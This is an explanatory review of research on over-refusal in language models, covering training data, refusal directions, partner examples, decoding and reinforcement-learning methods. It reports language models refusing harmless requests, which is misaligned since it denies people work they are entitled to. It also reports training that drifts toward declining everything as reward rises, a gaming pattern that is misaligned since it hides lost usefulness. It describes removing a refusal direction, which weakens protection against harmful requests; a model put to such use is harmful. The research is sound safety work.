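Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, propose that this repetition causes over-refusal. They measured the variety of words in the responses using entropy, which is higher when words are harder to guess from their frequencies alone. Entropy was 12.05 for general training data and 11.11, 10.05 and 9.18 for three safety datasets, with WildJailbreak the lowest. If the unit is bits, as seems likely, the general data are as varied as a choice among about 4,200 equally common words, and the WildJailbreak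 responses as a choice among about 580.

They then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on different mixtures of safety data and other data, and tested it on harmless XSTest requests.

| Share of safety data | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 40% | 84% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 100% | 97% |

More safety data generally led to more over-refusal, but the experiment didn't change the variety of that data, so it can't show that repetition was the cause. Testing this would require comparing equal amounts of repetitive and varied safety data. Repetition also can't explain why the model refused 63% of harmless requests when it had trained on no safety data. The general data may have contained refusals, or the small model may have given poor answers that counted as refusals.

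Liu and colleagues also found that safety data changed the model's internal activity, and they reduced over-refusal by adding a term to the training objective. In one place they say this term penalizes activity that is concentrated along a few directions, but their formula rewards it. The method may still work, but it provides little support for their explanation of what causes over-refusal.

### What a fixed refusal sentence teaches

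Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a more direct test by changing only the responses, not the requests. They split each refusal into a standard sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed, such as the legal consequences of counterfeiting money. They trained four models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, using different parts of the refusals. The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with after training.

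| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
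| Reasons only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Moving the refusal sentence from the beginning to the end raised compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 39% to 60%, although the content was nearly the same. Removing the sentence raised compliance to 71%, and to 80% when the reasons mentioned what the user had asked for.

Language models likely refuse some harmless requests because they write one word at a time. If every refusal in training starts with the same apology, the model only has to learn when to produce the first word of that apology, and a word like "kill" in the request may be enough to predict that. Once the response begins with an apology, a refusal naturally follows. If refusals have no standard opening, their first words have to be about the request itself.

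Even an opening that isn't a refusal can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safety response, the model complied with only 44% of harmless XSTest requests. Compliance was higher with fifteen different refusal sentences (55%) than with a single one, and higher still with no opening sentence. This supports the idea that repetition matters, an effect Liu and colleagues could not isolate in their experiment.

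In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only when a harmful training request contained a particular word, and otherwise gave only reasons. They then tested 50 harmless requests for each of five words. Using the sentence for harmful "shoot" requests reduced compliance with harmless ones from 88% to 72%, but compliance stayed at 88% or 90% when the sentence was used for another word. For "steal", compliance fell from 64% to 52%. The result for "money" is less clear because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence was used for "money", but also fell to 42% when it was used for any of the other words.

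This looks a lot like conditioning, in which a word that repeatedly appears with a refusal comes to produce one by itself. Yuan and colleagues found related evidence in trained models by using a method called SHAP to estimate which words had led to a refusal, then reducing the influence of those words. Llama-2-13B-Chat's compliance rose from 86.8% to 96.4% for harmless requests, but also from 28.5% to 44% for harmful ones, because the same words had contributed to both needless and necessary refusals. Rephrasing the requests to avoid those words worked better, with the model complying with 97.5% of harmless requests and 32% of harmful ones.

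Training on reasons alone may also weaken protection slightly. With Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 6% on one test and did not change on the other. With Mistral-7B, it rose on both, from 1% to 4% and from 0% to 6%. On four tests that included attempts to trick the model, training on reasons alone protected both models about as well as training on full refusals. The gain in harmless answers is far larger than any loss of protection, but whether it is worth it depends on how much harm the additional answers to harmful requests could do.

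### Refusal inside the model

If needless and necessary refusals came from exactly the same mechanism, reducing one would always reduce the other. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for a difference between the two kinds of refusal inside Llama-3.1-8B. At each stage of processing, this model represents the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless requests it answers from the average list for harmful requests it refuses gives a direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from a model's activity stops many refusals of harmful requests.

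Maskey and colleagues studied refusals of harmless tasks applied to sensitive text, such as translating the question "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. Removing the general refusal direction cut these over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but it cut refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. A more selective method, which made separate adjustments for each task, eliminated the over-refusals but still reduced refusals of harmful requests to 30%.

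They then asked how well a single direction could describe each kind of refusal across different tasks.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Llama, refusals of harmful requests mostly share one direction, while over-refusals vary much more by task. The difference is small in the other two models, so the finding may not apply to language models in general.

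The task also affected how often Llama refused. It refused 37% of harmless translation requests and 28% of requests to judge the sentiment of a text, but fewer than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle the words. The sets of texts differed in size, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, a rule based only on alarming words would not produce such large differences, because those words are present whether the user asks for a translation or for part-of-speech labels.

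Llama's internal representations of over-refused requests were also closer to those of harmless requests for the same task than to those of harmful requests it refused. This suggests that the model did not simply mistake a translation request for a harmful one. Over-refusal may therefore be more like recognizing a husky and still expecting it to bite than like mistaking it for an Alsatian. The comparison is tentative, because the main analysis included only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks.

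### How far the comparison with fear holds

Over-refusal and overgeneralized fear both spread to harmless things that resemble harmful ones. The refusal sentence that Kim and Kim attached to harmful uses of "shoot" also reduced answers to harmless uses, much as people avoided the harmless lookalikes in the flower experiment by Norbury and colleagues. The comparison doesn't require the model to feel fear or anything else, since the refusal direction in Llama is a pattern of numbers that makes certain words more likely. Even in animals, avoidance and fear don't always occur together, as with the dogs that jumped before their bodies showed any arousal.

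A language model in supervised training is also never hurt. It learns to refuse from responses that people or other models have written. The closest human parallel is therefore the avoidance that people learned from instructions or a film in the experiment by Cameron and colleagues. Those people, however, had already learned the fear from shocks.

The comparison is weakest in explaining why avoidance lasts. Developers choose the examples in supervised training, so a model cannot avoid the ones that would correct it, the way a person can stay away from dogs. If developers include the question about the Python process with a helpful answer, the model learns from that answer even if it would have refused.

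Supervised examples can correct a model that rarely answers harmless requests much faster than reinforcement can. Suppose the model can only answer or refuse a harmless request, and answers with probability p. With a softmax rule like the one in the section on dogs, each supervised example with a helpful answer raises the preference for answering in proportion to 1 − p. If the model instead learns by reinforcement from its own responses, with a reward of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing, the average change is proportional to p(1 − p). For a model that answers only 1% of the time, these values are 0.99 and 0.0099. The supervised correction is 100 times as strong because reinforcement changes the preference only when the model happens to answer.

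Many developers use reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. A model that almost always refuses a certain kind of request will rarely produce an answer that could earn a reward, so reinforcement learning can bring back part of the learning trap. Developers can avoid this by first using supervised examples to make helpful answers more common.

Supervised training can still teach a model to refuse harmless requests if the data lacks the right examples. Suppose every training request containing "kill" is harmful. A model that refuses all such requests then makes no mistakes in training, much like the trapped players in the bee game. The players missed the counterexamples because of their own avoidance, whereas the model misses them because the people who assembled the data left out harmless requests containing "kill".

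A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so refusing a harmless request doesn't change how likely the model is to refuse the next user. The mistake can therefore last until developers retrain the model. But over-refusal is easier to notice than a trapped bee player's mistakes. The programmer who asked about the Python process knows at once that the refusal was a mistake and can report it.

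## Training language models to tell harmless requests from harmful ones

If every training request that contains "kill" is harmful, the obvious remedy is to add harmless requests that contain the word, paired with helpful answers. Which requests developers add seems to matter more than how many.

### Harmless partners for harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harmful requests in a safety dataset. One request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Much of it is harmless, including the cabinet, the documents and the phrase "explain the steps". When training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate these harmless parts with refusal, just as it does the theft. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers.

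To extract the triggers, they asked the language model GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. The example became a question about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten request, they repeated the process. They paired the resulting 248 harmless requests with helpful answers and used them as training examples.

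The Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning shows why such partners could help. Suppose the cues "filing cabinet" and "steal" each add to a model's tendency to refuse, and training moves the total towards 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. If the cues start at zero and always occur together, each ends up at 0.5, so a harmless question about filing cabinets produces half the full tendency to refuse. Training on a harmless request for a recipe doesn't correct this, because the request contains neither cue. The harmless partner contains only "filing cabinet", so training on both versions moves that cue towards 0 and "steal" towards 1.

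Xue and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3 already modified to answer almost anything. They trained it to refuse harmful requests and added either the 248 partners or about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset to the training data.

| Test | Before safety training | With general examples | With harmless partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
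| Maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database tasks refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Hard OR-Bench lookalikes refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Average for harmless requests | 7% | 90% | 29% |
| Harmful requests answered | 83% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The partners removed about two thirds of the needless refusals, but the model also answered more harmful requests. In a version of Qwen2.5, the average refusal rate for harmless requests likewise fell from 67% to 28%, and answers to harmful ones rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. The loss of protection was larger when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised training. Needless refusals fell from 35% to 16%, while answers to harmful requests rose from 2.8% to 13.3%.

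They write that the partners brought refusals below their level before safety training. That is true of a few tests, but in the table above the model refused harmless requests more than four times as often as it had before that training. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so vague or useless replies counted as answers.

### How close the partners have to be

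To see how refusal spreads, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the partners in three steps. The first version changed only the wording, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop several, leaving, for example, a question about how to obtain documents from an office safely. After safety training with 80% of the weight on harmless examples, Llama 3 refused 71% of the original partners and 71%, 64% and 45% of the three rewritten versions. Before training, it refused at most 4% of each set. Refusals after training fell as the rewrites dropped more detail, a generalization gradient like those in the fear experiments.

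The rewritten partners were much less useful as training data. The model refused 21% of everyday requests when trained with the original partners, 55% with versions that could lack one detail, and 60% with the loosest versions, about as many as with general examples. This partly fits the example with two cues, since training on a partner that leaves out the filing cabinet can't correct the model's response to it. But that training could still correct the response to everything else in the request, so such a large increase in refusals is surprising, and the experiment needs to be repeated.

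Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's internal representation of each everyday request with those of the 5 to 20 most similar triggers, using layers from the fifteenth onwards. Requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to the triggers than requests it answered were.

This does not show that the similarity caused the refusals. The model in this test had trained only on refusals and refused about 95% of the triggers. Its later layers probably also represent the reply it is about to write, so two requests could look alike there because the model refuses both. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern in Llama 2 consistent with this explanation, in which harmful requests and harmless lookalikes formed separate groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. Comparing requests with triggers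 at an earlier layer would be a better test.

### Separating the two kinds of request

Even correct examples may not be enough to teach a model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Each training example changes the model's weights in some direction, and Chen and colleagues found that the changes from harmful requests point in similar directions and so add up, while those from harmless lookalikes are more scattered. Training on harmful requests can also make the model more likely to refuse a lookalike it was never trained to refuse. Suppose the change from a harmful request has an overlap of 0.6 with the change that would teach the model to refuse the question about the Python process, and 0.2 with the change that would teach it to answer. The harmful example then makes both replies more likely, but favours refusal by an amount proportional to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

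Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, removes the part of each lookalike's change that lies along the main refusal directions. It leaves the changes from harmful requests alone, because weakening them could weaken protection. It also pushes the internal representations of the two kinds of request apart. The researchers report relative improvements over the next best methods of up to 14% on over-refusal and 1.2% on safety.

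Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced contrastive refinement in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They found that during ordinary safety training, a model's refusals of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes rise together. They therefore added an earlier stage that uses 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful requests, all without answers. This stage makes representations in a middle layer more alike within each group and less alike between groups, while the later layers stay fixed. Like the practice that Lommen and colleagues gave their volunteers, it teaches the difference between the two groups but not how to respond to them. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies.

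With ordinary training alone, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of the OR-Bench lookalikes. Adding the XSTest lookalikes to that training raised the figure to 53%, and using them in the separate first stage raised it to 71%. The share of safe responses to harmful requests hardly changed, at 95%, 95% and 94%. The first stage reduced some general abilities. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

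Llama-3-8B answered 79% of harmless XSTest requests after ordinary training on a mixture of Alpaca examples and refusals similar to the one Xue and colleagues used. The 96% refusal rate they found on maths problems is therefore not a typical result of adding general examples, and the benefit of harmless partners may be smaller when measured against a stronger baseline.

### Changing the reply as the model writes it

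A model that refuses may still assign some probability to a helpful reply. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of different first words in Qwen3-8B's response to a harmless question about killing in a video game. "I", the start of a refusal, had a probability of 61%, while "Kill" and "Sure", which could start a helpful answer, had 0.9% and 0.4%.

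The method, adaptive contrastive decoding, leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each of the first few words of a reply, it runs the model once normally and once with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" Comparing the two sets of probabilities shows which words the instruction makes more likely. If both runs have the same most likely word, and the normal run gives it nearly as high a probability as the other run does, the method raises the probabilities of the words the instruction made more likely. Otherwise it lowers them. In the video game example, lowering them raised the probability of "Kill" to 90% and of "Sure" to 10%.

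Across three models and three test sets, refusals of harmless requests fell by an average of 10.35 percentage points, from 29.5% to 19.2%. Refusals of malicious requests barely changed. Qi and colleagues report a rise of 0.13 points, though their table gives about 0.08. When the researchers always weakened the refusal words, the models refused only 14.8% of harmless requests, but they also refused fewer malicious ones, 97.5% instead of 99.5%.

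Semantic routing calibration also works without retraining, but it intervenes inside the model. A language model has many attention heads, small components that each set how much weight to give every earlier word. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of requests with the same structure but different nouns, one harmless and one harmful. They identified the heads that gave much more weight to the harmless noun than to the harmful one, and argue that these heads wrongly connect harmless things with refusal.

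When the model seems about to refuse, the method turns these heads down and makes the first word less likely to be a refusal. For the rest of the reply, it mixes in predictions from an unmodified copy of the model that has a strict safety instruction. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of the lookalikes in OR-Bench, up from 34%. Wang and colleagues also tried adding OR-Bench lookalikes to the training data, which raised the figure to 76% without any intervention. Training examples alone therefore produced much of the improvement here, although the training and test requests came from the same benchmark.

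The next table compares four methods on the same two measures and on the rough measure of separation from the previous section. For contrastive refinement and semantic routing, the figures for harmless requests are averages over four benchmarks, excluding XSTest, which contrastive refinement used in training.

| Method and model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Separation |
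|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless partners, Llama 3 | 90% → 29% | 99.5% → 95.6% | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 28% → 12% | 95% → 94% | 2.2 → 2.7 |
| Semantic routing, Qwen2.5-7B | 28% → 8% | 95% → 92% | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Contrastive decoding, three models | 29.5% → 19.2% | 99.5% → 99.6% | 3.1 → 3.5 |

Every method made the models better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, so none merely made them answer more often. The starting points and test requests differ too much to rank all four methods, but contrastive refinement and semantic routing were tested on the same benchmarks. These two separate harmless from harmful requests about equally well, but semantic routing has a lower threshold for answering, so it refuses fewer harmless requests and gives unsafe responses to more of the harmful ones (8%, compared with 6% for contrastive refinement).

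### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often just confirms a decision to refuse. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, SEAR-1.5B, to consider harmful possibilities before giving a safe answer. On harmful requests, the model received more reward for more harmful reasoning, up to a limit, and was also rewarded for a safe answer. On harmless requests, it was rewarded for being helpful.

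At first they applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response. The reasoning became far more harmful than intended, even on harmless requests, and the answers became less helpful. Training became stable when they applied one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer.

Kim and Kumar plot the rates for harmless and harmful requests but give a figure only for the two combined, which was 0.930 compared with 0.892 when only the final answer earned reward. This score is the quadratic mean,

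√((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

which is generous to lopsided models. A model that refused everything would have a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0, and would still score 0.71. The score therefore cannot replace the separate rates.

The harmful reasoning plays a role similar to the simulated runs in SOOPER, where an agent can make mistakes without real consequences. But the reasoning can still do harm if someone reads it. In one of the published examples, the model works through the steps of a blackmail scheme before it refuses to help, so a developer would have to hide such reasoning from users.

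OpenAI's safe completions change what counts as a good response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training to refuse makes a model judge the user's intent, which is often unclear. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model was asked for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It gave full details for one wording and refused another that asked for the same information.

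With safe completions, the reward depends on the response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore encourages the model to help as far as it safely can.

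OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. In automatic grading, helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless requests and rose most on malicious ones, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of the improvement therefore came from more useful refusals.

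Some people with legitimate purposes may now get less help. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, withheld the figures that o3 had supplied for the pyrotechnic system and suggested safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead. These suggestions are useful to a licensed professional but don't answer the question. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative approach, in which the model refuses the same requests as before but its refusals are more explanatory and constructive.

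### When every sampled answer is a refusal

Reinforcement learning can improve only on what a model actually tries. A common method called GRPO samples several answers to the same request and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

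Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 99% of the time, and training samples eight answers to it, with a reward of 1 for helping and 0 for refusing. All eight answers will be refusals in 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of groups. The model learns nothing from the request in those groups, although helping would have earned the full reward.

One remedy, which *DAPO* (2025) describes, is to discard groups with identical results and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This can take a long time. If p is the chance of a helpful answer, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples needed to get both a success and a failure as

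1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

For p = 0.01 that is about 100 samples, and for p = 0.001 about 1,000.

The average refusal rate also understates the problem when some requests are harder than others. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the share of uniform groups is then higher than the share calculated from the average success rate. If a model always refuses nine of ten harmless requests and refuses the tenth 90% of the time, the average refusal rate is still 99%, but 94% of groups now contain only refusals. The model can never learn to answer the first nine requests by sampling.

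Nie and colleagues propose a fixed standard that scores every success as +1 and every failure as −1. In training on maths problems with groups of four, this raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. Under this standard, a group of eight refusals would discourage refusing, but the correction is weak when the model almost always refuses. With the softmax rule and a 1% chance of helping, each sampled refusal raises the preference for helping by an amount proportional to only 0.01, compared with 0.99 for a supervised example. Graded rewards, as in safe completions, also score some refusals higher than others, but this teaches the model to refuse more helpfully, not to answer.

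Reinforcement learning can also create a habit of refusing. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a scoring rule meant to stop models from making up facts. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and declining to answer earns 0. By the threshold formula from the first section, a model should decline only when its chance of being wrong is above 1/(1 + λ). Yet if answering everything loses points on average, training can push the model towards declining everything, including questions it can still answer correctly. In one experiment, this shift began within ten training steps.

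Developers usually try to prevent such a collapse by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. However, Che and colleagues show that both the reward and this penalty act on the decision to answer in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so the pull back towards answering fades as the model gets close to never answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress.

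Their solution is to make the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it. This amounts to response prevention, because the model can no longer avoid wrong answers by declining and so continues to learn which questions it gets right. The method suits factual questions better than dangerous ones, where the developer would not want the model to practise giving harmful answers.

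Developers can start with supervised examples for harmless requests. They could also use contrastive decoding to generate helpful answers that the model would rarely write otherwise, and train the model on those.

### New topics, longer conversations and later training

Most of these methods have had some testing on new material. Contrastive refinement improved results on four benchmarks not used in training, and training with harmless partners from a safety dataset reduced refusals of maths problems and database tasks. However, many of the benchmarks contain similar requests, which writers or language models built around alarming words. Even after training with harmless partners, Xue and colleagues' models refused 52% to 59% of the hardest OR-Bench lookalikes.

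Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones are a harder test of protection than openly malicious ones. With semantic routing, Llama-3-8B handled 90% of harmful requests safely on the main benchmarks but only 84% of the harmful XSTest requests, which are worded similarly to the harmless ones. In a different test, Kim and Kumar started the model's reasoning with harmful text written by another model. SEAR-1.5B still scored 0.90 for answer safety on one set of harmful requests, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model of similar size.

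Long conversations are a larger gap, since the main benchmarks consist of single requests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more testing in multi-turn conversations. Contrastive decoding adjusts only the first few words of each reply, which may not be enough if a conversation becomes harmful gradually. If a user explains early on why a request is harmless, a model that has learned to tell harmless from harmful requests in isolation may not use that explanation twenty turns later.

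It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models. Researchers applied competing rewards and the four methods in the table only to models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Qi and colleagues say they could not test models with 70 billion or more. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so developers need to retest it on both harmless and harmful requests whenever they train it further.
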